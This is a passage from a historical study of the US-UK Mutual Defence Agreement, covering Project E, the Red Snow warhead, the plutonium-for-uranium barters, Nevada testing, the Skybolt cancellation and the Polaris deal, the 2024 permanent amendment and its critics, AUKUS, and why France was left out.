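The treaty defines an atomic weapon as any device that uses atomic energy and is mainly meant as a weapon. This includes hydrogen bombs, and paragraph B of Article II makes no exception for them. Because paragraph B left the release of each design to American judgement, the exclusion of hydrogen bombs must have been American policy. If the policy was to match what Britain already had, the British probably ended the exclusion themselves by arriving with their own thermonuclear designs. The Atomic Energy Commission's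 report to the Joint Committee fits this explanation, because it described British work on both fission and thermonuclear weapons as advanced. On this reading, the exclusion lasted a few weeks, and the governments could drop it without amending the treaty.

### The working groups

Most of the activity under the agreement has since gone through joint working groups, known as JOWOGs. Each brings together British and American specialists in a fairly narrow subject. The two countries set up at least fifteen of them in 1959.

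The groups' subjects include computer codes, high explosives and how to work plutonium and beryllium. The groups have also studied how to put out plutonium fires, detect secret tests, handle waste and respond to a terrorist nuclear threat. They have worked on "one-point safety", which means designing a weapon so that it does not produce a nuclear explosion if an accident sets off its explosive at a single point.

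This is a different kind of sharing from the disclosure of nine designs over two days. A drawing goes out of date and may not show why the designers rejected the alternatives, whereas people who meet regularly can ask. Between 2007 and 2009, staff of the Atomic Weapons Establishment, as the Aldermaston laboratory is now called, made about 2,000 visits to American nuclear facilities. By 2014 the two countries had gone beyond exchanging information and were developing technology together for warhead safety and warhead electrical systems.

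### Borrowed bombs and a borrowed design

Britain got access to American nuclear weapons in two very different ways in these years. British aircraft carried American bombs under Project E, and Britain built Red Snow itself from an American design.

Project E supplied American bombs for the RAF's V-bombers, the long-range aircraft meant to attack the Soviet Union, because Britain had too few of its own. Britain had only ten atomic bombs in 1955 and fourteen in 1956, and at that rate it would not have had enough for the whole force until 1961. The two governments signed a memorandum on the terms in May 1957, more than a year before the Mutual Defence Agreement. The United States kept custody of the bombs, meaning physical and legal control, so Project E did not conflict with the ban on transferring weapons.

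American custody of the bombs limited how the RAF could use them. American personnel stored and maintained the bombs in secure areas on British bases, which British staff could not enter. Only the US president could release the bombs, and handing them over added ten minutes to the bombers' reaction time. Americans also had to guard the weapons at all times, so the RAF could not disperse its armed bombers to other airfields, as it wanted to.

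The first aircraft that the RAF adapted were smaller Canberra bombers, whose bomb doors opened less widely than specified. The solution was to cut half an inch off each fin of the bombs.

At first the United States supplied Britain's V-bombers with 72 bombs of up to 100 kilotons. After the 1958 agreement it offered to replace them with much more powerful thermonuclear bombs, and the British Treasury immediately asked whether Britain could stop making its own. The RAF objected. Its director of plans thought that relying on American bombs might lead Washington to underestimate British strength and pay less attention to British views. Duncan Sandys, the minister of defence, and the head of the RAF argued that Britain had to be able to start a nuclear war alone, and that it could not do so if half its force needed American permission.

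In July 1960 the Air Council, which ran the RAF, decided to phase out the American bombs in the V-bomber force by the end of 1962. A few Valiant bombers assigned to NATO kept theirs until 1965. The British Army in Germany also used American warheads under the same kind of custody, because they were quicker and cheaper to get than British ones. The last of these left in 1992. Britain seems to have minded American control much less for battlefield weapons than for the bombers meant to deter an attack on Britain itself.

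Red Snow was a British version of the W28, the warhead of the American Mark 28 bomb. The W28 had impressed British designers because it was lighter than Britain's Green Grass warhead and used much less fissile material, the most expensive part of a bomb. The Yellow Sun Mark 2 bomb, with Red Snow, cost £500,000, compared with £1.2 million for the Mark 1, with Green Grass. Britain also put Red Snow on Blue Steel, a missile that the V-bombers carried.

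Since Britain built these weapons and held them itself, no American officer had to hand them over. Britain still could not pass the design to another country, and it had promised to use American information only for defence plans in the mutual interest. If the United States had ended the exchange, Britain would have lost future information and perhaps supplies of material, but it would still have known how to build a W28. By contrast, if the United States had ended Project E, its personnel could have taken the bombs home.

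### Renewal and the end of the end date

Only Article III bis, which covers materials and parts, had an end date, though people often describe the whole treaty as having needed renewal every ten years. The date was originally 31 December 1969, and the two governments extended it repeatedly while making other changes to the treaty. By 2004, either side could end the information exchange on one year's notice without waiting for a five-year term to finish, according to the text reproduced in *US-UK Mutual Defence Agreement* (Butler, 2004). In 2014 the two governments widened the submarine article from a single propulsion plant to plants and parts in general.

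On 25 July 2024 the US and UK signed an amendment that deleted the end date, and it took effect on 14 November. IPFM, a panel of independent experts on fissile materials, considered the deletion the key change in *The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024). The amendment does not commit either country to supply anything in particular, since quantities, timing and terms are still "as may be agreed". According to the UK Defence Journal's *Britain proposes removing expiry date from UK-US nuke pact*, it also keeps whatever the two countries have shared protected if either of them ends the agreement.

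British critics objected mainly that Parliament would lose an occasion to review the agreement. David Cullen of the Nuclear Information Service, a research group that monitors British nuclear weapons, said the aim was to put it "beyond democratic accountability in perpetuity". *Poodles and puppet masters* (2024), an article by the campaign group Beyond Nuclear International, quotes him and complains that the changes went through without debate, though it also mentions a debate in the House of Lords. The London CND's *Mutual Defence Agreement becomes a permanent nuclear pact* makes the same objection about parliamentary responsibility.

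A committee of peers also questioned officials, and the UK Parliament published the transcript. Lord Fox pointed out that the governments could have made the treaty permanent ten years earlier, and asked what had changed and which country had wanted it. Joe Pitt-Rashid, one of the officials, did not really answer the question. He said that many of the amendments were "more about housekeeping" than a change of intent, and that, with the treaty becoming permanent, it made sense to include provisions that might be useful later.

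Another objection is that the agreement conflicts with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which obliges its members to work towards disarmament. The Arms Control Association's *UK, U.S. Seek Indefinite Extension of Nuclear Cooperation Pact* reports that seven members of Parliament requested a debate on 2 September 2024 on the ground that the extension violated the treaty. The British American Security Information Council had obtained a similar legal opinion in 2004. British governments have always rejected the argument and maintain that the agreement fully complies. The ban on transferring complete weapons supports their claim that the agreement does not spread nuclear weapons, but it does not answer the complaint about disarmament, because the agreement exists partly to maintain British nuclear forces.

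Until 2024, the agreement's end date forced ministers to bring an amendment before Parliament every ten years. Future governments will not face that deadline, so Parliament has lost a check, though a weak one. In 2004, Butler reported, the government declined to allow time for a debate and would not give campaigners an official copy of the current text. She had to print one that researchers had put together from an American legal database. In 2024, the deadline led to a hearing, a Lords debate and a motion.

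### Submarine reactors for Australia

The 2024 amendment also allows either country to supply the other with naval reactors, parts and the information needed to build them. Until then, the submarine article had provided only for American sales to Britain.

By then the two countries had also decided to share this technology with Australia. In September 2021 the three governments announced AUKUS, a security partnership that would help Australia acquire conventionally armed, nuclear-powered submarines. It also covers other military technology, including AI. That November they signed an agreement to exchange information on naval reactors, and in August 2024 a broader one that allows the transfer of reactors and their fuel. Britain could hardly have offered this alone, because its submarine reactors derive from one it bought from Westinghouse and Article VII bars it from passing on American technology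 without permission.

Australia has no nuclear weapons, so it could not meet the substantial progress test, but that test applies to weapons and not to ships' reactors. Australia will receive its reactors as complete, sealed units that never need refuelling, whereas in 1958 Britain received the information to make its own.

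## What did Britain gain, and what did it give up?

The 1959 amendment allowed the two countries to trade nuclear materials, which is the easiest part of the bargain to measure because both governments have since published the quantities. Britain also gained a submarine reactor, a place to test its weapons and, in time, American missiles. It gave the United States bases and came to depend on American decisions. These gains and concessions can't be measured in a common unit, and people who agree about the facts still disagree about whether Britain did well.

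### Plutonium for uranium

Between 1960 and 1979 Britain sent the United States about 5.4 tonnes of plutonium. It received 7.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 6.7 kilograms of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used in nuclear weapons. These figures come from *Plutonium and Aldermaston*, an audit that the UK Ministry of Defence released in 2000. The American account, the US Department of Energy's *Plutonium Acquisitions*, matches the British figures almost exactly.

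Britain traded plutonium for American enriched uranium, so each country sent what it found easier to make. Britain had reactors at Calder Hall and Chapelcross that could produce both plutonium and electricity, while the United States had huge gaseous diffusion plants for enriching uranium. According to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*, John McCone, who had replaced Strauss as chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told Eisenhower in January 1959 that the deal would save Britain from having to build a diffusion plant and would help the United States get the extra plutonium it needed for small weapons. Much of the uranium Britain received ended up as submarine fuel.

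According to the memorandum, McCone also reported that Britain wanted to buy about fourteen tons of plutonium for cash, which can hardly be right. The British audit found that only 16.83 tonnes reached Aldermaston from all sources in nearly fifty years. Of this, 0.47 tonnes came from the United States, in transfers that are still classified, and the same amount went back. Later in the conversation, McCone counted on "receipts from the United Kingdom" to help meet American needs, which makes sense only if Britain was supplying the plutonium. The note-taker may have confused plutonium with uranium, since he also put the first uranium purchases at about fourteen tons.

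The trade took place in three parts, which officials called Barters A, B and C.

| Barter | Years | British plutonium | Source | American use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1960–69 | 0.5 tonnes | Military reactors | Some military use before 1964 |
| B | 1964–69 | 4.1 tonnes | Partly civil reactors | Civil plutonium not for weapons, by American assurance |
| C | 1975–79 | 0.8 tonnes | Military reactors | Some in weapons |

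Barter B caused political trouble in Britain because some of the plutonium came from ordinary power stations. The Mutual Defence Agreement allowed the United States to use the plutonium in weapons, but in 1964 the Americans promised not to. The prime minister, Sir Alec Douglas-Home, told the Commons that April that the plutonium would be used for civil purposes, as a minister later reminded the Lords (Hansard, 1989).

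For decades nobody outside government could check much of this. Margaret Thatcher, then prime minister, declined to give even the proportions of civil and military plutonium, saying they might help someone work out how much enriched uranium Britain had received for defence (Hansard, 1984). A defence minister later said that what became of the plutonium was a matter for the US government, and pointed to the 1964 assurance (Hansard, 1995).

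The audit has since supplied the quantities, but it could not trace the material because British plants reprocessed civil and military fuel together. The UK Government compares its records to bank accounts, which show the right balance but don't track individual notes. The American promise therefore covers a recorded amount of plutonium, not specific material.

### The price of a gram

In 1958 the Joint Committee complained that the United States would pay too much for British plutonium, at $30 a gram when it cost Britain $12 to make. Some summaries of the complaint have the trade backwards, with Britain exchanging its own uranium-235 for American plutonium, but the complaint makes sense only if the United States was buying the plutonium.

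The $12 figure may not be Britain's production cost. In the mid-1950s the United States offered other countries exactly $12 a gram for plutonium they had made with American uranium, according to a document in an online archive hosted by ICAAD, a human rights organisation. The committee may therefore have been comparing the price for Britain with the price for everyone else, and a later writer may have mistaken the second for a British production cost. Either way, members suspected a hidden subsidy. The plutonium that Britain eventually sent would have cost about $161 million at $30 a gram, against $64 million at $12.

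Swapping materials let the governments avoid setting a cash price for most of the plutonium, but they still had to agree on an exchange rate. In January 1959 the Americans were offering one gram of uranium-235 for each gram of plutonium, and the British wanted two and a half. McCone thought they could settle at two.

According to the published totals, Britain received 1.4 grams of enriched uranium for each gram of plutonium it supplied, plus the tritium. A reactor uses one neutron to make an atom of either tritium or plutonium, and a plutonium atom is about eighty times as heavy, so making 6.7 kilograms of tritium takes roughly as much reactor capacity as making half a tonne of plutonium. If we count that half tonne as exchanged for the tritium, Britain received about 1.5 grams of uranium for each gram of the remaining plutonium.

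So Britain got a better rate than the Americans first offered, but a worse one than McCone had been ready to accept. The comparison is rough, because the rate may have changed over twenty years and because most of the foreign plutonium DOE acquired was "fuel grade", which is less suitable for weapons and presumably worth less to the Americans.

### Testing in Nevada

Britain carried out 24 underground nuclear tests in Nevada between 1962 and 1991, more than half of all the tests it has ever held.

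Britain could have started testing in Nevada with its first bomb. In 1951 Truman agreed to a test there on condition that Americans ran it and only selected British scientists took part. Britain would have had to share its results without seeing American ones, and the United States would not have had to provide the site again. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, added that if the bomb failed in front of the Americans "we should look very foolish indeed". Britain tested the bomb in Australia instead.

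By the early 1960s Britain had fewer choices about how and where to test nuclear weapons. It had given up testing in the atmosphere in 1958, and in 1963 it signed a treaty that banned such tests. In November 1961 Macmillan asked President Kennedy for the use of the Nevada test site, and the first British test there took place the following March. The Mutual Defence Agreement does not mention the site, but the Americans cited the agreement as the basis for the arrangement. Britain supplied the device and the instruments to measure it, and the United States supplied almost everything else. Both countries got the data. The president and his National Security Council had to approve every test.

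The early tests were useful largely because some of them went wrong. The first tested a British warhead derived from an American design called Tsetse. British engineers had used a safer but weaker explosive, and the yield was too low for the intended weapon. A test in September 1964 failed because of a fault in an American-made part, and Britain repeated it successfully a year later. The repeat showed that each new submarine warhead could use less plutonium, which saved 166 kilograms across the stockpile and £2.5 million in production costs.

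In October 1992 President George H. W. Bush signed a spending bill to which Congress had attached a halt to nuclear testing. Britain had closed its Australian range in 1967 and had nowhere else to test, so its testing stopped too, though it had no say in Congress. British officials had seen this risk in 1951. They were still right to accept it in 1961, because the alternative was probably to do without most of these tests.

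British scientists kept working in Nevada on subcritical experiments, which use nuclear material but don't cause a nuclear explosion. Britain chose to give up nuclear testing by signing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 and ratifying it in 1998.

### Thor, Holy Loch and Skybolt

Britain hosted sixty American Thor missiles, which stood in eastern England until 1963 and could reach the Soviet Union. The RAF operated them, but Americans had custody of the warheads and both governments had to agree to a launch. Given how early the two governments had settled the terms for hosting them, the missiles were more a contribution to the alliance than a concession in return for the treaty.

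The submarine base at Holy Loch, in western Scotland, was closer to a straight exchange, and it came about because Britain had given up on its own missile, Blue Streak. The missile was meant to replace the V-bombers, but it used liquid fuel and sat in a fixed position, so a surprise attack could have destroyed it before launch. In an American record of the 1962 Nassau conference, published by the National Security Archive (1962), Macmillan said Britain had spent about £60 million on Blue Streak. He said the missiles would have stood near towns on a small, crowded island, exposed to observation and to "agitators", and that he had told Eisenhower the British would "chuck it if they could get anything else".

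Eisenhower offered Macmillan Skybolt, a ballistic missile that an aircraft could launch far from its target, which would keep Britain's V-bombers useful for years. Britain would pay only for the missiles it bought, and the United States would cover all the development costs. In return, the US Navy could base its Polaris submarines at Holy Loch. The two leaders agreed on this in March 1960, and the British government cancelled its own Blue Streak missile the next month.

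The terms were good, but the missile did not yet exist. A British study group had also looked at Polaris, but considered it unproven and thought Britain could not have it at sea before the early 1970s. Britain was left with one plan for its future deterrent, which depended on a missile that the US Air Force was in charge of developing.

At the end of 1962 the Kennedy administration cancelled the Skybolt missile because the United States had other missiles, some of them at Holy Loch, and no longer needed it. For the Americans this was an ordinary decision about military spending, but Britain had no replacement. British scientists had successfully tested a warhead for Skybolt in Nevada on 7 December, and within two weeks Macmillan was in the Bahamas trying to get a different missile.

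He had no legal claim. The Mutual Defence Agreement did not oblige the United States to supply missiles, or to keep developing one that an ally had ordered. Britain had also already met part of its side of the bargain by giving the Americans their base.

### Nassau and Polaris

Kennedy and Macmillan met at Nassau in the week before Christmas. Kennedy offered to pay half the cost of finishing Skybolt, or to sell Britain another air-launched missile called Hound Dog. Macmillan refused both and asked for Polaris. The Americans wanted to supply it only for a proposed Multilateral Force, a nuclear force that several NATO members would share. That would have ended Britain's separate deterrent.

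Kennedy gave way on the main point. The agreement announced on 21 December committed Britain to using its Polaris force for the defence of the Western alliance, except where the British government decided that "supreme national interests are at stake". It gave nobody else the right to make that decision. A prime minister could therefore set aside the duty to the alliance in the kind of emergency in which he might consider using the weapons.

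Macmillan's most effective argument was his political weakness at home. When the two sides fell out over money a few weeks later, he had his ambassador tell Kennedy that a breakdown would probably bring down the British government. From the same bargaining position, Britain might not have got Polaris if it had been a less close ally, or if the president had cared less about who governed in London.

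The two governments disagreed over who should pay to develop the A3, a new version of Polaris that the British wanted. American officials expected to spend more than $700 million on it by 1968 and asked Britain to contribute. Peter Thorneycroft, the British defence minister, objected. Robert McNamara, the American secretary of defense, replied that Congress would not accept a deal in which the United States paid the whole cost. Macmillan offered an extra 5 per cent on the price of each missile. Kennedy remarked that this "was not the most generous offer he had ever heard of", but accepted it. McNamara, who thought the British were paying too little, applied the 5 per cent to the fire control and navigation systems as well, which added about £2 million.

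Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state, and David Ormsby-Gore, the British ambassador, signed the Polaris Sales Agreement on 6 April 1963. The United States sold Britain missiles, launch tubes and fire control equipment, and Britain built the submarines and the warheads. Britain supported the Multilateral Force in principle but kept it out of the agreement's text.

British planners calculated that they would need eight submarines with 128 missiles to match what Skybolt would have done. They decided that a force able to destroy twenty Soviet cities would deter almost as well as one able to destroy forty, so they settled on four submarines. The Treasury estimated the cost at £314 million by 1972–73. The First Sea Lord, Sir Caspar John, had called Polaris a "millstone" around the navy's neck, but the Royal Navy completed the submarines on time and for less than expected.

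Macmillan's Polaris deal may also have hurt Britain's bid to join the Common Market. President de Gaulle vetoed the application within a month of the deal, although Polaris was at most one of his reasons.

### A narrower weapons programme

The 1958 agreement and the Polaris missile sale depended on each other. The Polaris A3 missile carried an American warhead, the W58, which the British knew nothing about. The president had to approve releasing information about it under the Mutual Defence Agreement, and in January 1963 a team from Aldermaston went to Livermore to see the details.

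Even with American design information, Britain could not copy the American warhead. British weapons used a different conventional explosive, and British plutonium had a different mix of isotopes, so Aldermaston had to design and test its own warhead. The American information saved a great deal of work, but Britain would have gained little from it without its own laboratory.

Britain's weapons laboratory did less original work after the agreement. In August 1958 the British had shown the Americans seven designs, but within a few years they were building Red Snow, a warhead based on an American design. Britain lacked the money to develop a full range of weapons and now had less reason to try. Using American designs saved money at the time, but it left new British designers with fewer projects to learn from.

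The Americans also limited what they would tell Britain. During the Polaris talks, the US Navy gave a British team a list of forbidden subjects, including the devices that help a warhead get past missile defences. The navy believed the Nassau agreement did not cover these. Britain later ran its own expensive programme, Chevaline, to get its Polaris warheads past Soviet defences, and tested parts of it at the Nevada site. Because so much British technology now had American origins, Britain needed American permission to share it with anyone else.

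### What the United States got

The plutonium was useful to the Americans but not essential. Britain supplied a little under 5 per cent of the 111.4 tonnes that, by DOE's count, the United States acquired between 1944 and 1994. But in 1959 McCone was counting on the British deliveries to help meet a large military requirement. He told Eisenhower that he had first expected to need two new reactors as well, and that raising the power of existing ones had cut this to one.

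American weapon designers gained ideas from the British. An American assessment from around the time of the first meeting, also in ICAAD's archive, describes one British method as new and of great interest to American designers. It does not favour adopting any complete British weapon, and notes that the British had done little to make theirs one-point safe. The Atomic Energy Commission also learned more about the overall state of British work than it had disclosed about its own. According to the US State Department's *Letter From Acting AEC Chairman to Eisenhower*, the British indicated their general progress and what they still needed. They were the weaker party and wanted help, so they had more reason to be frank.

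The Royal Navy gave the United States considerable information about designing submarines and making them quieter, in return for reactor technology. The base at Holy Loch let American submarines patrol from a port much closer to the Soviet Union than any in the United States, and it outlasted the missile that Britain had accepted in exchange.

The agreement also brought a political benefit. In 2004 President George W. Bush told Congress, in a message that Butler quotes, that it was "in our interest" to help Britain keep a credible nuclear force. An enemy would have to consider that either the American or the British government might use nuclear weapons to defend NATO. Some American officials had seen this as a drawback in the early 1960s, when they wanted a single allied force under firm control.

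### How independent is the British deterrent?

In 1982 the two governments amended the Polaris Sales Agreement to cover Trident, the missile Britain uses now. As with Polaris, Britain avoided most of the development cost and built its own submarines and warheads.

Supporters call this force independent because a British prime minister can order it to fire without American permission, which few specialists dispute. Launching the weapons requires no American code, and no American officer has to release them, as one had to under Project E.

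Critics point to how much of Britain's nuclear force comes from the United States. British submarines collect their missiles from a shared stock that the US Navy maintains in Georgia. Britain's National Audit Office found that most of the spending on developing and producing the Trident warhead took place in the United States, which supplied special materials, components and services. There is also evidence that the warhead is similar to the American W76, or even based on it. In *Britain's Thermonuclear Bluff*, published in the London Review of Books, Dombey and Grove note the irony that Britain first wanted hydrogen bombs to influence American nuclear policy, but the United States ended up with substantial power over British policy.

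Most of this disagreement disappears once we specify how long Britain would have to manage alone. If a war began next week, the missiles on patrol would work even if Washington objected, and an enemy would have to take them seriously. If the United States withdrew its help for good, Britain would lose the means to service the missiles and eventually the force itself, though outsiders can only guess how long that would take. Britain would then have to develop a missile from scratch, which it last attempted on this scale with Blue Streak.

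Critics therefore have a stronger case about procurement than about war. Thatcher's government first chose an earlier version of Trident, then switched to the larger D5 after the United States decided to do the same. The earlier missile would have met British needs, but Britain would have been the only country operating it, which shows that a supplier can influence a buyer's choices without threatening it.

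The United States also cancelled Skybolt and ended testing for its own reasons, not to punish Britain or change British policy, and Britain had to live with the results. British ministers had worried about an American veto over firing, but the harm they suffered came from budget decisions and a vote in Congress.

The bargain was reasonable despite Britain's dependence on the United States, because Britain got a submarine force that it could not have built alone for a similar price. American presidents have chosen to keep supplying that force for sixty years, but any of them could have chosen to stop.

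### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Campaigners argued at the 2004 and 2024 renewals that the Mutual Defence Agreement breaches the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Both countries belong to the treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, ten years after they signed the agreement.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a weak basis for objecting to American nuclear help to Britain. Article I bars a nuclear power from transferring nuclear weapons to "any recipient whatsoever" and from helping countries without them to make them. But no complete weapons change hands, and the second ban does not cover help to Britain because the treaty recognises it as a nuclear power. The treaty also does not ban the sale of missiles without warheads.

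The agreement is harder to reconcile with Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which commits the parties to pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. Critics say that a country cannot honour this commitment while arranging decades of help to keep its weapons effective, and Bush described the purpose of the 2004 renewal to Congress in almost those terms. The indefinite extension of 2024 strengthens their case, because it suggests that neither government expects to give up its weapons.

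The governments' claim that they comply has some support in Article VI, which sets no deadline and does not forbid a nuclear power from maintaining its weapons in the meantime. Britain has also shown restraint. It announced in 1995 that it had stopped making fissile material for explosives, and in 1998 it reduced the number of warheads it planned to hold and published the size of its plutonium stock. But Britain took these steps by itself, and Article VI requires negotiation with others.

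No court has settled the question. The Marshall Islands, where the United States tested many of its nuclear bombs, sued Britain at the International Court of Justice over its general duty to negotiate nuclear disarmament. In 2016 the judges dismissed the case without ruling on the merits, because they found that the two countries had no legal dispute when the case began.

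## Why was France left out, and what did it do?

On 5 July 1958, two days after he signed the agreement with Britain, Dulles visited Charles de Gaulle in Paris. De Gaulle, the wartime leader of the Free French, had returned to power five weeks earlier, as a revolt in Algeria brought down the Fourth Republic. France belonged to NATO and hosted its headquarters, but it had not yet tested the atomic bomb it was building. It therefore failed the substantial progress test, and Dulles could not legally offer it weapon designs.

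### A bomb already on the way

De Gaulle founded the CEA, France's atomic energy commission, in 1945. France had its first experimental reactor in 1948 and its first five-year atomic plan in 1952, according to the CEA's history of its weapons directorate (2025). That plan paid for reactors that could make plutonium. In the mid-1950s the short-lived governments of the Fourth Republic moved towards a weapon, mostly in secret, and in April 1958 Félix Gaillard, then prime minister, ordered preparations for a test in early 1960. De Gaulle kept to that order after he took office.

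Suez had convinced many French politicians that they needed the bomb. After American pressure ended the attack on Egypt, Macmillan moved closer to Washington, while the French concluded that they could not count on the Americans in a crisis.

### The American objections

In June 1958 Hervé Alphand, the French ambassador in Washington, asked officials and members of Congress how the new amendments might apply to France. On 27 June he told Dulles that he had found plenty of goodwill. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he suggested that Dulles could tell de Gaulle that cooperation would be possible once France showed it had a stable government. Dulles replied that when the amendments took shape "there was not much sympathy for France becoming a nuclear power". His colleague Burke Elbrick added that the worry was less about a fourth nuclear country than about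 the fifth, sixth and seventh that might follow it.

France could do little about this objection. Tests, laboratories and factories would eventually satisfy the statute, but each would also add to the State Department's fear that one European country after another would get its own bomb. American officials worried most about West Germany.

Americans also doubted that France could keep secrets. Frédéric Joliot-Curie, the CEA's first scientific head, was a Communist. The French government dismissed him in 1950, but suspicion of the CEA lasted. The U.S. State Department's *Paper Prepared in the White House* (1959) describes security as "a prime stumbling block" to French hopes of getting a submarine reactor. By then the French had agreed to run that project through their armed forces, which American officials had cleared, rather than the CEA.

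Eisenhower was less hostile to helping France than his officials were. William Burr of the National Security Archive, who edited the Wilson Center's declassified documents in *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975*, writes that Eisenhower was willing to share weapons technology with France but that the Atomic Energy Act prevented it. Dulles and others wanted to "drag their feet". Officials resisted proposals in 1960 to loosen the Act for France, and Eisenhower never pressed Congress on France's behalf as he had on Britain's.

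### Dulles in Paris

Dulles made de Gaulle two offers, recorded in the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1958). First, the United States would train French forces to use American nuclear weapons and help adapt French equipment to carry them. The allies would agree on plans in advance, so that nobody would have to wait for a political decision in Washington during a major attack. Second, the United States would help with nuclear propulsion for submarines. Dulles said that France could decide for itself whether to build a bomb, but that it would be wasteful if one NATO member after another built its own.

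De Gaulle replied that France would set off an atomic explosion "within some months", though it might need 25 years to build a significant force. He had no objection to receiving American weapons, or American help in making French ones, since either would save money, but he opposed American control. If the order to use the weapons had to come from the United States or from NATO's supreme commander, an American general, the proposal "had little interest". He wanted France to control all nuclear weapons on its soil, including the warheads of American forces there, with the Americans taking part.

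Dulles offered France an arrangement like Project E, which the RAF had accepted as a stopgap and disliked. The offer did not include a design that France could build and hold itself, as Britain soon would with Red Snow. So we can infer little from de Gaulle's refusal about how he would have answered an offer on the terms Britain got.

Nobody in the American record mentions the agreement that Dulles had just signed with Britain. De Gaulle brought up Congress when he remarked that the Soviet government used the Communist Party as an excuse, "much as you do the American Congress".

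### The memorandum of September 1958

In the summer of 1958, American troops landed in Lebanon and British troops in Jordan, and the United States nearly went to war with China over islands in the Taiwan Strait. France had little say in any of this, though as an American ally it might have had to share the consequences.

On 17 September de Gaulle sent a memorandum to Eisenhower and Macmillan. The French text, attached to a friendly letter to Eisenhower (de Gaulle, 1958, *Lettre et mémorandum du général de Gaulle au général Eisenhower*), begins with the complaint that the allies shared the risks but not the decisions. De Gaulle argued that NATO covered only the North Atlantic, while France had responsibilities in Africa, the Indian Ocean and the Pacific. He added that the allies had left world strategy to Washington because they expected the American nuclear monopoly to last, and it had not.

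De Gaulle proposed a new organisation, with France as a direct member, to take joint political decisions on world security. It would also draw up strategic plans, notably for the use of nuclear weapons, and carry them out if necessary. It would oversee regional commands for the Arctic, the Atlantic, the Pacific and the Indian Ocean. He asked for talks in Washington among the American, British and French governments. Until they agreed, France would not develop its part in NATO any further, and it might invoke the clause that allowed members to review the treaty.

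In the memorandum, de Gaulle asked for a say in whether the United States used its bombs, and did not ask for weapon designs. Britain had lost that say in 1948 and never regained it, so he was asking for more than the British had in the part of nuclear policy that mattered most to an American president.

Paul-Henri Spaak, NATO's Belgian secretary general, told Dulles that the alliance would end if de Gaulle pressed the proposal, because the Italians and Germans would not tolerate it. His warning appears in another U.S. State Department *Memorandum of Conversation*.

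Dulles gave de Gaulle his answer in Paris on 15 December, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1958). He said he was happy to consult more, particularly about Africa, but only informally. A formal body, he argued, would give one country a veto over others, and building it on top of NATO would "wreck what exists". Earlier in the conversation, de Gaulle had told him that, as things stood, France would not increase its contribution and would refuse American missile bases and nuclear storage on its territory unless it controlled them.

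De Gaulle repeated his demands in a handwritten letter the following May. *Memorandum From Acting Secretary of State Dillon to President Eisenhower* lists three of them: nuclear cooperation, with a French role in decisions on the use of nuclear weapons; a common policy for areas such as Africa; and organised three-power consultation across the world. Douglas Dillon wrote that the United States was "unwilling or unable to meet fully these requests", and he doubted that any letter would satisfy de Gaulle. He recommended that Eisenhower briefly acknowledge the letter and suggest that the two presidents talk when they next met.

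### Fuel without a reactor

The submarine offer Dulles had made in July fared a little better. By March 1959 the administration was working on two versions of it, either a complete reactor for France or just the fuel for one that France would build itself. A White House summary from that month lists the obstacles to the complete reactor. Rickover believed the nuclear submarine was America's last major secret, and Senator Anderson agreed. Nine months earlier Anderson had told Ambassador Alphand that he was sympathetic to France, but Dulles had warned Alphand not to rely on remarks made socially.

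France then strengthened Anderson's case. That month, de Gaulle withdrew France's Mediterranean fleet from NATO command (National Museum of the United States Army, 2019). American officials had told Alphand that this would make it harder for the president to win the Joint Committee's approval for a reactor. The withdrawal created no legal barrier, but the committee already distrusted France.

On 7 May 1959 the United States and France signed an agreement that covered only fuel. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* describes it as a sale of enriched uranium, over ten years, for a land-based prototype submarine reactor. On the same day Britain got the amendment to its 1958 agreement that opened the way to weapon parts and fissile material.

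The fuel agreement was small but fairly durable. In June 1964, when relations were much worse, France asked for 63 kilograms of uranium-235 under it, and by late November Washington had still not decided. In *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President's Special Assistant*, Rusk urged the White House to agree quickly. He argued that the amount would hardly help French weapons and that refusing would look like "reneging" on a firm commitment. The French land prototype had started up in 1964, and the first French nuclear submarine, Le Redoutable, was launched at Cherbourg on 29 March 1967, according to Theatrum Belli's *5 février 1956 la France posait les fondements de sa souveraineté nucléaire*.

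### From the Sahara to the hydrogen bomb

France exploded its first atomic bomb in the Algerian Sahara on 13 February 1960. The yield was about 70 kilotons, several times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The CIA, which had followed the preparations, estimated that France had probably made 15 to 25 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium by July 1959 and could be making 100 kilograms a year by the end of 1960.

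The test did not bring France much closer to American help. One explosion fell well short of the standard the Joint Committee had set in its report on the 1958 bill, and the test also made the political objections more urgent. American officials meeting in Paris that May discussed a plan that would have given France an independent capability much earlier. Herter was sure the British and Germans would oppose it, and Farley said in *Memorandum of Conversation* that he thought the smaller NATO countries would be uneasy too. The Kennedy administration made a defence agreement with France in 1961, but like those with other NATO members, it concerned planning and training.

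Macmillan wanted to help the French, partly because he wanted Britain to join the Common Market and de Gaulle could keep it out. He sounded out Kennedy in the spring of 1961, but Kennedy refused. Britain could offer little without American permission.

After agreeing at Nassau to sell Britain Polaris, Kennedy offered France the missile on similar terms. De Gaulle rejected the offer at a press conference on 14 January 1963. He said France had neither submarines that could launch Polaris nor thermonuclear warheads to put on it, and that joining a multilateral force would defeat the purpose of having its own deterrent. His first objection was fair. Polaris was useful to Britain because Aldermaston could already build hydrogen bombs and could study the American warhead under the Mutual Defence Agreement. American diplomats hinted that everything was open to discussion, but nobody made de Gaulle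 a firm offer to help with warheads.

At the same press conference, de Gaulle rejected British membership of the Common Market. He argued that Britain's trade, farming and overseas ties made it unlike the six members, and that if Britain joined, the Community would become part of an Atlantic one under American direction. The Nassau agreement supported his argument, but he had already been discouraging about British entry when Macmillan visited him at Rambouillet just before Nassau.

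In March 1966 de Gaulle told President Johnson that France would leave NATO's integrated military command. Foreign troops had to leave the country within about a year, and NATO moved its headquarters to Belgium. France remained a member of the alliance.

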